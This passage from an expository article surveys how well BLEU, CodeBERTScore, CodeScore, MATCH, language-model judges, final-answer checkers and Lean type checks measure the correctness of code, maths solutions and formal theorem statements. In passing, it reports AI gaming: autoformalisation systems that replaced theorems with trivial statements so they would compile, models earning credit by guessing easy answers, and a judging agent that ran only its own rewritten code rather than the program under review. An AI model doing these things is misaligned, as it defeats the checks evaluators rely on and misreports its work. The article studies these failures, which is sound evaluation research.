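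Nikiema, Djiré and colleagues (2025), in *How Small Transformation Expose the Weakness of Semantic Similarity Measures*, tested small changes like these on working solutions to APPS problems. They made 561 pairs by changing a program without affecting its behaviour, by renaming variables, changing the layout or adding unused code. They made another 561 pairs by breaking the program, for example by changing `+` to `-` or `==` to `!=`, and ran the tests to confirm that it no longer worked. They then compared the two programs in each pair using one CodeBERT vector per program, which is a simpler method than CodeBERTScore's token matching.

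Programs with harmless changes had an average similarity to the originals of 0.998, and those with harmful changes averaged 0.999. The broken programs scored slightly higher because a harmful change often affects only one symbol, while renaming affects many. Even solutions to different problems had a similarity of 0.966.

Nikiema and colleagues attribute much of this to cosine similarity and report improvements of 24 to 66% when they used Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two vectors. The change separated unrelated programs, whose score dropped to 0.33. But broken programs still scored higher than harmless variants, at 0.76 compared with 0.69, and the gap was larger than with cosine similarity. Euclidean distance may help to find unrelated code, but this experiment provides no evidence that it helps to find a wrong operator.

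*On the Limitations of Embedding Based Methods for Measuring Functional Correctness* tested CodeBERTScore on answers from ten models to two sets of Python problems. Its correlation with passing the tests was 0.16, slightly below the 0.19 for plain edit similarity. The two metrics agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.89, so CodeBERTScore's neural network seems to have added little beyond a count of character edits.

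The averages in that paper are also misleading. On HumanEval, Code Llama 13B passed only 1.8% of the problems but averaged 0.71 on CodeBERTScore, while StarChat2 passed 36.6% and averaged 0.50. Code Llama 13B normally solves about a third of these problems, so something probably went wrong when the researchers ran it or extracted its answers, and a useful score should have exposed the problem.

### Training a model on test results

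CodeBERT was not trained to predict whether programs work. Dong and colleagues addressed this with CodeScore, a model trained to predict the share of tests an answer would pass and the probability that the answer runs at all. CodeScore takes the answer as input, along with the reference, the task description or both.

To create training examples, they ran hundreds of thousands of model-written programs against extended test suites, with an average of 181 tests per APPS problem. The training penalty for each program has two parts:

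Loss = (predicted share of tests passed − actual share)² − log(probability given to the actual outcome, runs or doesn't run)

CodeScore requires tests for training but not for scoring new answers, so it is faster than running the tests. On 33,395 answers to APPS problems, BLEU took 26 seconds, CodeScore took about 19 minutes, and running all the tests took the equivalent of about six days.

CodeScore's rank correlation with the actual share of tests passed was 0.70 on these answers, compared with 0.18 for CodeBERTScore and 0.12 for BLEU. But only about 37 of the 33,395 answers passed every test, so the result mainly shows that CodeScore can rank incorrect programs against each other. A better test was a set of HumanEval answers that CodeScore was not trained on, 16% of which passed every test. Its correlation on those answers was 0.66, twice CodeBLEU's 0.33 and close to the 0.70 obtained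 by running the original eight or so tests per problem.

How much CodeScore penalises one wrong symbol depends on how many tests that symbol causes to fail. The even-numbers line with 1 in place of 0 fails almost every test, so a perfectly trained CodeScore would score it near zero. The age check with `>` in place of `>=` passed three of its four tests, so its training target would be 0.75, and even a perfect prediction would overstate its quality.

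MATCH works without a reference answer. Ghoummaid, Tchuiev and colleagues (2025), in *MATCH*, use one network to turn the task description into a vector and another to do the same for the code. The score, f, is the cosine similarity of the two vectors. During training, the penalty depends on whether the program passed its tests:

Loss = 1 − f for a correct program

Loss = max(0, f − m) for a wrong program, where m is a chosen margin

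This training method, called contrastive learning, pulls correct programs towards their descriptions and pushes wrong ones away until their similarity to the description falls below m. A correct program can score well even if it is written differently, because the score doesn't compare it with a reference program. But changing 0 to 1 alters only one token of the input, and the code's vector will move far only if training has made the network sensitive to such changes.

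In one of the paper's own examples, a nearly correct program is supposed to return every word with a given number of consonants, but it fails to remove capital vowels before counting. It scores 0.774 on MATCH. Ghoummaid and colleagues present this as an advantage for developers, who can easily fix a small bug, and recommend unit tests where correctness matters. As a measure of correctness, though, the score is clearly too high.

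### How well the scores agree with the tests

Ghoummaid and colleagues compared these scores and ICE-Score on two sets of Python answers. ICE-Score uses a language model to grade the code from the task description. The table gives Kendall correlations, which Dong and colleagues calculate as the share of answer pairs that a score puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order.

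| Score | Needs a reference? | HumanEval, Python | MBPP-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Yes | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| ROUGE-L | Yes | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| CodeBLEU | Yes | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| CodeBERTScore | Yes | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| ICE-Score | No | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| CodeScore, from the description only | No | not tested | 0.34 |
| MATCH, best version shown | No | 0.67 | 0.37 |

The HumanEval column uses pass or fail, and the MBPP-Eval column uses the share of tests passed. If we leave out ties, a correlation of 0.36 means that the score orders 68% of pairs correctly, and 0.67, the best result in the table, means 83%. On MBPP-Eval, MATCH orders about 69% of pairs correctly. BLEU orders about 57% correctly, which is not much better than the 50% expected from guessing.

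CodeBLEU improves very little on BLEU in either column, and ROUGE-L beats CodeBLEU on MBPP-Eval. CodeBERTScore's advantage is also modest. In Zhou and colleagues' own tests on HumanEval in four languages, it averaged 0.405, compared with 0.308 for BLEU and 0.400 for METEOR, an older overlap score that also matches related words.

MATCH's lead calls for more caution, because its developers ran the comparison and had trained MATCH, but not BLEU, on other answers from the same datasets. They split the HumanEval answers at random into training and test sets. If answers to the same problem ended up in both, the test was easier for MATCH than scoring answers to new problems would have been.

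The HumanEval answers also came from code-davinci-002, an old Codex model. Its mistakes may be cruder than those of current models, and so easier to detect. We can't infer from any of these correlations how well the scores would work when almost every answer is correct or close to correct.

ICE-Score's low result in Python isn't typical. On the same problems translated into Java, it reached 0.62, and in JavaScript and C++ it had higher Kendall correlations than either version of MATCH in the main comparison. Ghoummaid and colleagues ran it with GPT-4o, which is long out of date, so the table is weak evidence of how well a language model can judge code today.

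### Asking a language model for a verdict

A language-model judge reads the task and the code and decides whether the code is correct, without running it or needing tests or a reference answer. It can detect that `x % 2 == 1` selects odd numbers, which none of the four parts of CodeBLEU can do. It can also misread the task. In one example from the MATCH paper, a judge called ICE-Score gives the top score to a program that adds up the wrong digits of a number.

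Later methods divide the evaluation into steps. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Reference-less Automatic Code Validation and Refinement* (2025) describes one for Bash, a language for controlling computers by typed commands. A language model describes what the task requires and what the code does, then checks whether the two descriptions match. The check misses a wrong symbol if the model describes what the code was probably meant to do instead of what it does.

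Older models often made this mistake. Gu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Counterfeit Conundrum*, tested judges on wrong programs that looked plausible. On HumanEval, for example, they used only wrong programs that passed at least 10% of the tests. Half of the programs shown to the judges were correct, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time. GPT-3.5 and two open models were right about 60% of the time, and their errors were mostly accepting wrong programs. GPT-4 was right about 80% of the time. When asked to work out a wrong program's output, the weaker models often gave the output of a correct program instead.

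*On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (Crupi, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models as judges of Java and Python functions. GPT-4-turbo was the best judge, but it accepted half of the wrong functions. By the end of 2026, that error rate was no longer typical.

In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) gave six recent models short Python and Java programs, some correct and some with a planted bug. When the models gave only a verdict, they accepted 1.0% of the buggy programs. One bug swapped two arguments in a function that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Claude Haiku 5.5 traced the calls for 35 and 21, found that the function would keep calling itself with the same numbers, and suggested a fix that worked.

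The judges' main weakness was rejecting correct code. They rejected 10.6% of the programs labelled correct, but many of those labels were wrong. Farrag checked the rejected programs against the task descriptions and searched for inputs that would break them. In total, 79 programs that had passed an earlier check were faulty. Excluding them lowered the rejection rate to 3.7%. This figure may be slightly too low, because Farrag looked for faults mainly in programs that a judge had rejected and so probably missed some in programs that every judge accepted.

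The same pattern appears in hardware design. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 models as judges of modules written in Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. The test used 114 pairs of modules, each with one correct and one buggy version. The models saw one module at a time and could not simulate it. The table shows five of the 12 models.

| Judge | Buggy modules accepted | Correct modules rejected |
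|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 13.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% | 28.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 58.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.3% | 41.2% |

Eleven of the 12 judges accepted at most 3.5% of the buggy modules. GPT-4.1 scores well on this measure only because it rejected most of the modules it saw, so a judge's accuracy on buggy code alone is a very poor measure of how well it judges code. Judges rejected correct modules after misapplying a rule of the language or inventing a requirement that the task didn't mention.

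Mahmud also used the same 42 designs to compare bugs in code written by language models with bugs made by a program that changed a single operator in a correct module. Across 504 verdicts on each kind, the 12 judges missed 28 model-written bugs but only 9 changed operators. This may be because a changed operator stands out, while a model-written bug sits in code that otherwise looks right. If so, language-model judges are most reliable on single-operator errors, which overlap scores handle worst.

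In the experiment by Nikiema and colleagues, GPT-4o rated how similar two programs were and separated harmless variants from broken ones much better than CodeBERT did, with average scores of 0.97 and 0.62. But it gave pairs of correct solutions of very different complexity an average of only 0.63, and DeepSeek-V3 scored such pairs lower than the broken variants (0.71 against 0.78). Both models were rating similarity, and a broken copy is very similar to the original. A language model used as a judge should instead be asked whether the code does the task.

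*Bias in the Loop* (2026) notes that judges' decisions also depend on the model, the task format and the prompt. In Mahmud's tests, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 70% to 86% when it had to reason step by step before giving its verdict. When the verdict came first, models sometimes contradicted it in their explanation but could no longer change it. A majority vote over five answers from the same model didn't help, because the five votes were identical more than 90% of the time.

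Judges can reject more correct programs when asked for more than a verdict. When Farrag also asked for an explanation and a fix, the judges rejected 5.9% of correct programs instead of 3.7%, while the share of buggy programs they accepted hardly changed. A judge that can run code can still be inaccurate. One such coding agent accepted none of the buggy HumanEval programs but rejected 18.2% of those labelled correct. In nearly all the runs where it used commands, it ran only its own rewritten version and never the program it was judging.

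These error rates are low enough for some benchmark uses. If a model solves 80% of a set of problems, a judge that accepts 1.0% of wrong answers and rejects 3.7% of correct ones would give it a score of about 77%. If the judge rejected 10.6% of correct answers instead, the score would be about 72%. As with BLEU, a judge could still rank two models in the wrong order if it rejects one model's style more often. All the programs in these experiments were short and self-contained, and many of the tasks are old and public, so solutions may have been in the judges' training data. The judges could be considerably less accurate on a large, unfamiliar project.

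### When these scores are worth using

If good tests exist and the code can run safely, running it is the better check. The alternatives are most useful when either condition isn't met. Ghoummaid and colleagues point to Verilog and the old business language COBOL, for which tests and automatic tools can be scarce, and to private company code with little available documentation. Code may also depend on equipment or services that the evaluator doesn't have.

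In such cases, a recent language model given the task description is probably the best choice for judging individual answers. The evaluator should first test it on similar programs whose correctness is known, including near misses and correct answers in unusual styles, and report how many wrong programs it accepted and how many correct ones it rejected. The evaluator should then use the same judge and prompt for every model being compared, because Farrag's six judges rejected from 1.9% to 24.8% of the programs labelled correct.

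CodeScore and MATCH are more useful when there are too many answers for a large model to read, such as when a developer wants to pick the most promising few out of thousands and test only those. They need training data from similar tasks, and a high score still isn't evidence that a program works. CodeBLEU and CodeBERTScore need a reference answer and are poor at detecting small mistakes, so they are of little use for checking correctness.

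A judge can also help when tests exist but are weak. Crupi and colleagues found that a function with an empty body passed all the tests for 9 of the 230 Java problems in CoderEval, a benchmark of programming tasks. For another 17, a function that only returned a fixed value such as 0 passed. A competent judge would reject those functions. When a judge and the tests disagree, someone can look for an input that shows which is right. Farrag found 39 faulty programs in one round of such checks. For 29 of them, a judge had already identified the fault that the tests missed.

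## Maths problems: arithmetic slips and final-answer checks

A reference answer to a maths problem might read: "She buys 3 boxes of 12 pens, so 3 × 12 = 36 pens. She gives away 9, so 36 − 9 = 27 pens are left." A model writes the same text, except that it gives 34 for 3 × 12 and then correctly subtracts 9 to get 25.

The slip changes three of the 31 tokens: both 36s become 34, and the 27 becomes 25. The table compares this solution with a correct one that is worded differently: "There are 3 × 12 = 36 pens, and 36 − 9 = 27 remain."

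| | Slip carried through to 25 | Correct but reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Matching 1-grams | 28 of 31 | 14 of 17 |
| Matching 2-grams | 24 of 30 | 10 of 16 |
| Matching 3-grams | 20 of 29 | 7 of 15 |
| Matching 4-grams | 16 of 28 | 5 of 14 |
| Brevity penalty | 1 | 0.44 |
| **BLEU** | **0.73** | **0.24** |
| Longest common subsequence | 28 | 13 |
| **ROUGE-L (F1)** | **0.90** | **0.54** |

The three wrong numbers are just far enough apart that no n-gram contains two of them, so each one breaks a different set of n-gram matches. Even so, the wrong solution scores three times as high on BLEU as the correct one.

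The scores also depend on where the slip falls. If the model gets 36 right but writes 26 instead of 27 for the subtraction, only one token is wrong. BLEU rises to 0.91 and ROUGE-L to 0.97, although the final answer is still wrong. If the model instead miswrites the first 36 as 34 but then calculates 36 − 9 = 27, the scores are again 0.91 and 0.97, but the final answer is right. Neither formula gives extra weight to the final answer.

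### How a final-answer check works

A final-answer check ignores the working and checks only the final answer. The prompt usually asks the model to put this answer in a marked place, such as inside `\boxed{}`, a command in the typesetting language LaTeX that draws a frame around a formula. Software then extracts the answer, normalises it, for example by removing spaces and currency signs, and compares it with the known answer.

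A plain text comparison would reject 0.5 when the known result is 1/2. A numeric comparison turns both into decimals and allows a tiny difference. Madhyastha (2025), in *Task-Aware Evaluation and Error-Overlap Analysis for Large Language Models*, counts an answer as correct if

|value of the model's answer − value of the known result| ≤ 0.000001

The program behind this formula can read plain numbers, fractions and simple square roots, but not answers that contain letters, such as (x + 1)² where the known result is x² + 2x + 1. Such answers need a symbolic comparison, in which algebra software subtracts one expression from the other and checks whether the difference simplifies to zero. Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, used the algebra library SymPy to score Minerva, a Google model with extra training on mathematical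 text. This let them accept √3/3 where the known result was 1/√3.

The size of the allowed difference matters too. With the formula above, 0.0000001 and 0.0000005 count as equal, although one is five times the other. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of automatic checkers, describes one that accepts an answer off by one whenever the known result is 10,000 or more, probably because its tolerance grows with the size of the number. That makes sense for a measurement, but if the answer to a counting problem is 10,000, then 10,001 is wrong.

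### Where extraction and parsing fail

Gupta and Joshi report that changing only how the final answer is extracted can shift scores by up to 10 points on MATH, a widely used set of school competition problems. One simple method is to take the last number in the text. This gives 27 for the pens reference, but 36 for a model answer that ends with "so she keeps 27 of the 36 pens". Asking the model to mark its final answer avoids this error only if the model complies. In *Semantic Self-Consistency*, Knappe, Li and colleagues (2024) found that smaller models sometimes ignored the layout of the examples in the prompt, so the software couldn't read some of their answers. A low score can therefore reflect poor formatting as well as poor maths.

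Even after the software has extracted the final answer, it may mark a correct answer wrong because it is written differently from the reference. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples of equivalent answers: 0.5π and 90°, and 3 hours and 180 minutes. A checker needs the context of the question to match them. Answers in words are even harder to match. Mao, Kim and Zhou (2024) point out in *CHAMP* that "no solution" and "none" can mean the same thing, so they used GPT-4 to compare answers instead of matching strings.

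*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) sorts many wrongly rejected answers by cause. The most common cause was ordinary language in either the model's answer or the reference answer. Next came formatting differences, such as missing spaces, and then differences in notation, such as an interval in one answer and an inequality in the other. *General-Reasoner* (2025) adds another case, in which a model answers a multiple-choice question with the text of the right option instead of its letter.

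Answer-checking software can also alter the reference answer. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a checker that could do this when it read the answer directly. Putting the answer inside `\boxed{}` first, as if a model had written it, solved the problem.

Such details make checkers hard to compare. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit in which four configurations of common maths checkers received the same rewritten versions of known results, all certified as mathematically equivalent. One configuration accepted 95.2% of the rewrites and another only 53.8%. Two configurations of the same library disagreed on 49.9% of them. Naming the software therefore isn't enough for anyone to reproduce a score, just as naming BLEU isn't enough without specifying the tokeniser.

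### How often the checkers are wrong

Huang and colleagues tested three popular rule-based checkers on solutions to problems from four maths datasets. GPT-4o labelled each answer as correct or incorrect, and its labels closely matched those of two people on a sample of 1,000. When a checker accepted an answer, the answer was correct more than 99% of the time. But the checkers rejected 14% of the correct answers on average, and 22% on one of the harder datasets. On a set of general science questions, one checker rejected more than half of the correct answers.

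Xu and colleagues collected 226,000 answers that a rule-based checker had marked wrong and found that 38.5% of them were correct. Two language models had to agree before an answer counted as correct, and a manual review of 200 such answers found only one mistake. This finding is compatible with the 14% figure, because 38.5% is a share of the rejected answers and 14% is a share of the correct ones. For example, if a model is right on 80% of problems and the checker rejects 14% of those correct answers and all the wrong ones, the checker rejects 31.2% of all answers, and 36% of those rejected answers are correct.

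A language model can compare answers more flexibly, but it may also accept wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi quote these error rates for a rule-based checker and a language model on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH:

| Checker | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 10.4% | 0% |
| Language model | 16.2% | 33.6% |

To see what this does to a benchmark score, let a be the share of answers that are really correct, r the share of correct answers that the checker rejects, and w the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then

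Measured score = a × (1 − r) + (1 − a) × w

A model that is right 80% of the time would score 72% with the rule-based checker and 74% with the language-model checker. A model that is right 30% of the time would score 27% with the rule-based checker but 49% with the language-model checker. The language-model checker would therefore overstate the weaker model's accuracy by 19 points and cut the gap between the two models from 50 points to 25. In practice, the checkers' error rates will vary from one model to another, so the distortion could be smaller or larger.

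Gupta and Joshi mention a stricter model-based checker, trained to score maths solutions, that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. The wrong answers in that test were artificial, so they may have been easier to reject than real mistakes.

Where rules alone aren't enough, Huang and colleagues recommend applying the rules first and using a language model to check only the answers the rules reject. This raised the share of correct answers accepted by about three percentage points, and more than 98% of the accepted answers were still right. Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model, found 51% of the correct answers that the rules had rejected. The best specially trained checker found 86%, but about 10% of the answers it accepted were wrong.

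The case for a model-based checker is strongest outside pure maths. *General-Reasoner* tested both kinds of checker on 50,000 answers from many subjects, all of which Gemini 2.0 Flash had judged correct. A rule-based checker accepted 22.2% of them and a trained model accepted 78.7%. Gemini can make mistakes, so some of the rejections may have been right, but that is unlikely to explain a gap this large. All these figures come from models that are now old, many of them small. A large current model would probably be a better checker, as recent ones are when they judge code.

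Unlike thin unit tests, rule-based checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers, so their maths scores are more likely to be too low than too high. Huang and colleagues found that the rules rejected a larger share of correct answers from stronger models, which they attribute to the more complex problems that only those models can solve. The scores can therefore understate a real improvement.

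### Comparing overlap scores with final answers

There is less evidence that overlap scores mislead on maths than on code, and much of it is indirect. Madhyastha scored the outputs of 17 models on multiple-choice questions, instruction-following tasks and maths problems. The results include the share of maths answers with the right numeric value, and token F1, an overlap score that combines precision and recall for single words and ignores their order.

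| Model | Token F1 | Numeric answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 6.1% | 81.8% |
| GLM 4.5 Air | 1.6% | 80.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.7% | 64.5% |
| Marin 8B | 1.6% | 18.8% |
| OLMoE 7B | 3.5% | 13.7% |

OLMoE, a small open model, has the lowest numeric score of the 17 models. Yet its token F1 is five times that of Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model that gets almost two-thirds of the numeric answers right. GLM 4.5 Air and Marin have the same token F1, but their numeric scores differ by 61 points. Excluding ties, the model with the higher token F1 also has the higher numeric score in 62% of pairs, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

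This is a weak test of overlap scores on maths, because the F1 column pools several kinds of free-form task. It can show that F1 ranks models in the wrong order, but not that it inflates the scores of wrong solutions. No model's F1 reaches 7%. Madhyastha attributes the low values to missing references and to valid answers that share few words with the reference. Long solutions may also lower F1, since their precision is low when the reference is short. The numeric column covers only answers that the software could read, so a model's figure is too high if its unreadable answers are mostly wrong. Madhyastha did no significance tests.

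Knappe and colleagues report a similar reversal for older models. GPT-3.5 was far more accurate than Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B on AQuA-RAT, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems (59.4%, against 24.8% and 25.6%). It also beat both on SVAMP, a set of short word problems. But it scored lower than either on ROUGE-N, which counts shared n-grams. The researchers attribute this to GPT-3.5 writing more detailed solutions than the brief ones in the datasets. However, their ROUGE-N scores are averages over three datasets, one of which consists of yes-or-no questions that aren't about maths.

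BLEU did much better in the same paper. On both maths datasets, GPT-3.5 had a higher BLEU score than Llama 2 and Mistral. The paper's five models form ten pairs, and BLEU puts nine of them in the right order on each dataset, all except Llama 2 and Mistral. Knappe and colleagues say they found no correlation between accuracy and BLEU, but the table they refer to lists BLEU beside the accuracy gain from their method, not accuracy itself. They also don't make clear which texts the BLEU scores compare. With five models of very different ability, this result, like the comparisons on code, is at most a hint that BLEU can rank models.

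Overlap was much less useful for choosing between solutions. Knappe and colleagues weighted several solutions to each problem according to their shared 2-grams. GPT-3.5's accuracy on AQuA-RAT fell to 25.3%, compared with 59.4% for a simple majority vote on the final answer. Llama 2's fell to 15.5%, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options.

Two earlier studies of errors within individual solutions seem to contradict each other. *ReCEval* (2023) reports almost no correlation (−0.04 to 0.10) between ROUGE-L and errors in step-by-step reasoning. *ROSCOE* (2022) added errors to MATH solutions, for instance by negating or removing a step. ROUGE-L separated the altered solutions from the intact ones perfectly, with a correlation of 1.0 for every kind of error.

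The likely explanation is that the intact solutions in *ROSCOE* were the references themselves. A copy of the reference scores 1, and any change to it lowers the score. The results for ROUGE-1, which counts single words, fit this explanation: its correlation was zero when the researchers shuffled or swapped steps, because reordering leaves the same words in the text. ROUGE-L can therefore detect that a solution differs from the reference, but the test didn't measure whether it can tell a harmful difference from a harmless one. A benchmark metric has to make that distinction, because models write their own solutions.

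### Correct solutions seldom copy the reference

Minerva's correct solutions to MATH problems rarely matched the wording of the reference solutions closely. To test whether the model had memorised the references, Lewkowycz and colleagues sampled 256 solutions to each of the 5,000 test problems from the 62-billion-parameter version, then calculated BLEU between the correct ones and the reference. Only 160 problems (3.2%) had a correct sample with a BLEU of 80 or more out of 100, and those samples tended to be short.

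Lewkowycz and colleagues then removed the samples most similar to the references and took a majority vote among the rest. Accuracy held up even when only samples with fairly low BLEU scores remained. They took this as evidence against memorisation. It also means that a benchmark requiring a high BLEU score would have marked Minerva wrong on nearly every problem it could solve.

One problem asks for the speed of a particle whose position at time t is (3 sin(t/4), 3 cos(t/4)). The reference solution uses the fact that the particle moves round a circle of radius 3 and takes 8π units of time for each lap, so its speed is 6π/8π = 3/4. Minerva reached the same answer by a very different method, differentiating the position to get the velocity and then calculating its length.

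The Minerva analysis is good evidence that BLEU understates correct solutions, but not that it overstates wrong ones, because Lewkowycz and colleagues calculated BLEU only for correct samples. Chen and colleagues compared the BLEU scores of right and wrong programs from Codex, but none of the studies above does this for solutions to the same maths problem. For now, the claim that an arithmetic slip barely lowers the score rests mainly on how the formulas work. The pens example shows that this can happen, but how often it happens when models write in their own words is unknown.

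### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A final-answer check can also overstate quality. Suppose a model writes "3 × 12 = 34" and then "34 − 9 = 27". The two mistakes cancel out, so the check accepts the solution. BLEU wouldn't reveal the mistakes either, since it gives this solution 0.82.

Lewkowycz and colleagues read Minerva's solutions to 100 MATH problems, 20 from each of five difficulty levels. They estimate that 8% of the solutions with the right final answer had incorrect or incomplete reasoning. The share was below 5% at the easiest level and 30% at the hardest.

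Giving a model more attempts at a problem makes it more likely to reach the correct answer through faulty reasoning at least once. Minerva reached the correct answer at least once in 256 attempts on 84.5% of the problems. The researchers inspected problems where the majority vote was wrong and only one attempt was correct, and found faulty reasoning in about 30% of those correct attempts. After allowing for this, they could conclude only that Minerva had reached the correct answer with sound reasoning on more than 68% of the problems.

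Mao and colleagues found a much larger gap in 2024 with CHAMP, a set of 270 competition problems. Each of four models solved about a quarter of them, and the researchers checked every step of the solutions by hand.

| Model | Right final answer | Fully correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 56.7% | 22.4% |
| GPT-4 | 54.4% | 17.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 34.3% | 6.0% |
| PaLM 2 Medium | 19.1% | 1.5% |

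GPT-4 Turbo's percentages correspond to 38 right answers on 67 problems, 15 of them with sound reasoning. The reasoning for the other 23 contained at least one error.

CHAMP's construction helps to explain the difference from MATH. Many of its problems originally required a proof, and Mao and colleagues rewrote them so that software could check the answer. One required a proof that 323 divides a certain expression for every even n. In the new version, the model has to list the possible remainders, and the only one is 0. A model can try one or two values of n and guess that the others give the same remainder. Always giving the most common answer to each type of question would score 33.0%, only slightly less than GPT-3.5.

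All four models in that table are long out of date, and current ones make far fewer of these errors. But any model can still get credit on a final-answer check by guessing when the result is easy to guess.

Final answers still ranked the four models correctly, and Mao and colleagues consider them a plausible proxy for overall solution quality. They were less reliable for measuring progress. Adding relevant theorems and hints to the prompt raised GPT-4's share of fully correct solutions from 17.6% to 33.8%, but its share of correct final answers slipped from 54.4% to 52.9%, so a benchmark that checked only final answers would have missed the improvement. In *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2024) report the reverse for models specialised in maths, whose final answers could improve on hard problems without any overall improvement in reasoning.

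Xia and colleagues also tested automatic ways to find flawed reasoning, using 159 solutions that all reached the right answer, 83 of which contained a mistake along the way. Given one sound and one flawed solution chosen at random, two scores based on vector similarity would rank the sound one higher about 57% and 50% of the time, where chance is 50%. A 34-billion-parameter model trained on human judgements of individual steps would do so 91% of the time.

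### Grading the whole solution

A proof has no final number to extract, so someone or something has to read it. Under the instructions for human judges in *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a proof counts as correct if it would earn at least 5 of 7 points, and a small calculation mistake that is easy to fix loses about one point. A proof fails if it skips a long algebraic calculation or relies on a theorem that doesn't exist. A final-answer check can therefore reject a careful solution with one slip that these judges would pass, and accept a lucky guess that they would fail.

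Grading proofs takes experts' time, so researchers have tried using language models instead. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) compared a model's grades with and without a reference solution or marking scheme. Without them, the model gave weak proofs too many points. When the researchers read the 20 proofs on which the two sets of grades differed most, they found that 80% were well presented but contained a fundamental logical error. Fluent style raised the model's grades, much as familiar phrasing raises an overlap score.

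The reference solution helped here even though the grading did not measure token overlap. Mao and colleagues had found a similar effect with GPT-4 Turbo as a judge. It recognised 58.1% of error-free solutions as correct without a reference and 80.6% with one. A grader can use a reference to see what a proof must establish and still accept a proof that takes a different approach.

Model graders can also be too harsh. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* describes solutions in which a model tries one approach, abandons it and then gives a complete proof. Human graders mark the final argument, but the automatic grader sometimes deducted so many points for the abandoned attempt that a correct proof scored close to zero. It could also deduct points twice for one mistake, once for the mistake itself and again for the steps it prevented. The grading prompt in *Can LLMs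 Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) states that abandoned attempts don't reduce the mark.

Few evaluators will want to grade every solution in full when problems have numeric answers. They can instead read a random sample of the solutions that passed the final-answer check, with extra cases from the hardest level, as Lewkowycz and colleagues did. The share with faulty reasoning roughly indicates how far the final-answer score overstates the model's mathematical reasoning.

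## Formal mathematical statements: type checks and proofs of equivalence

A proof written in a formal language such as Lean doesn't need a human grader, because software checks every step. But most mathematics exists only in ordinary language, and translating it into a formal language takes time and expertise. Autoformalisation means doing this translation automatically, and language models now do it on a large scale.

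Lean checks a proof only against the formal theorem. If that theorem mistranslates the original statement, even a correct proof establishes the wrong result, so researchers need to score the translation itself. Several teams have used BLEU for this, comparing the model's statement with a reference translation.

### One changed symbol makes a different theorem

Lu, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *FormalAlign*, picked one problem at random from their test data. It asks for a proof that z/x = 7/25, given that x is not 0, 2x = 5y and 7y = 10z. In Lean, the statement looks like this:

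```
theorem ratio (x y z : ℝ)
  (h0 : x ≠ 0)
  (h1 : 2 * x = 5 * y)
  (h2 : 7 * y = 10 * z) :
  z / x = 7 / 25 :=
```

The first line names the theorem and declares three real numbers. The next three lines state the conditions, the last line gives the conclusion, and the proof would follow the `:=`.

Lu and colleagues scored four altered versions of this statement and one unrelated theorem. BERTScore, the second score in the table, compares tokens by their vectors, as CodeBERTScore does for code.

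| Change | Effect on the theorem | BLEU | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| `x ≠ 0` left out | False when x, y and z are all 0 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| `8 * y` instead of `5 * y` | False: the ratio is 7/40 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| `x = 0` instead of `x ≠ 0` | False: Lean defines 0/0 as 0 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Rational numbers instead of real ones | True, but less general | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Unrelated theorem | A different problem | 0.12 | 0.90 |

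The BLEU scores are close to what the formula gives. If every symbol counts as a token, the statement has 47 tokens, and changing one in the middle gives a BLEU score of 0.94. Leaving out a condition lowers the score more, mainly because the brevity penalty applies. A correct translation can score much lower, because writing a, b and c instead of x, y and z lowers BLEU to 0.50 without changing the mathematical meaning.

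This is only one problem, so it shows that such errors can score well but not how often they do. The change to rational numbers is also a debatable error, because the original problem doesn't say what kind of numbers x, y and z are.

### What a type check can and can't catch

All five statements passed the Lean compiler. Lean's type check confirms that a statement is well formed. It rejects missing brackets, operations on the wrong kind of object and names that don't exist. *Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking* (Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that invented a type called `IrratNum`. But `2 * x = 8 * y` and `2 * x = 5 * y` are both well-formed equations between real numbers, so Lean accepts both. Similarly, Python's syntax check accepts `x % 2 == 1` in a function that should add up even numbers.

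The type check doesn't test whether the statement is true either. To type-check a statement without proving it, people put `sorry` where the proof should be. Trying to write a real proof would expose the three false versions in the table, because they can't be proved, but the version with rational numbers is provable.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *FormalRx*, had a language model insert errors into correct Lean statements. Roughly four in five of the about 70,000 altered statements compiled. Some errors that compile also look right on paper. For example, Lean rounds negative results up to zero when subtracting natural numbers, so 3 − 5 is 0, and a formula copied faithfully from a textbook can have a different meaning in Lean.

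A system can also pass the type check by stating almost nothing. *ShadowBench* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest in which 27 teams' programs translated theorems and proofs. On average, 61.6% of a team's answers compiled. Many of the low-scoring answers had replaced the theorem with a trivial statement.

### Proving that two statements agree

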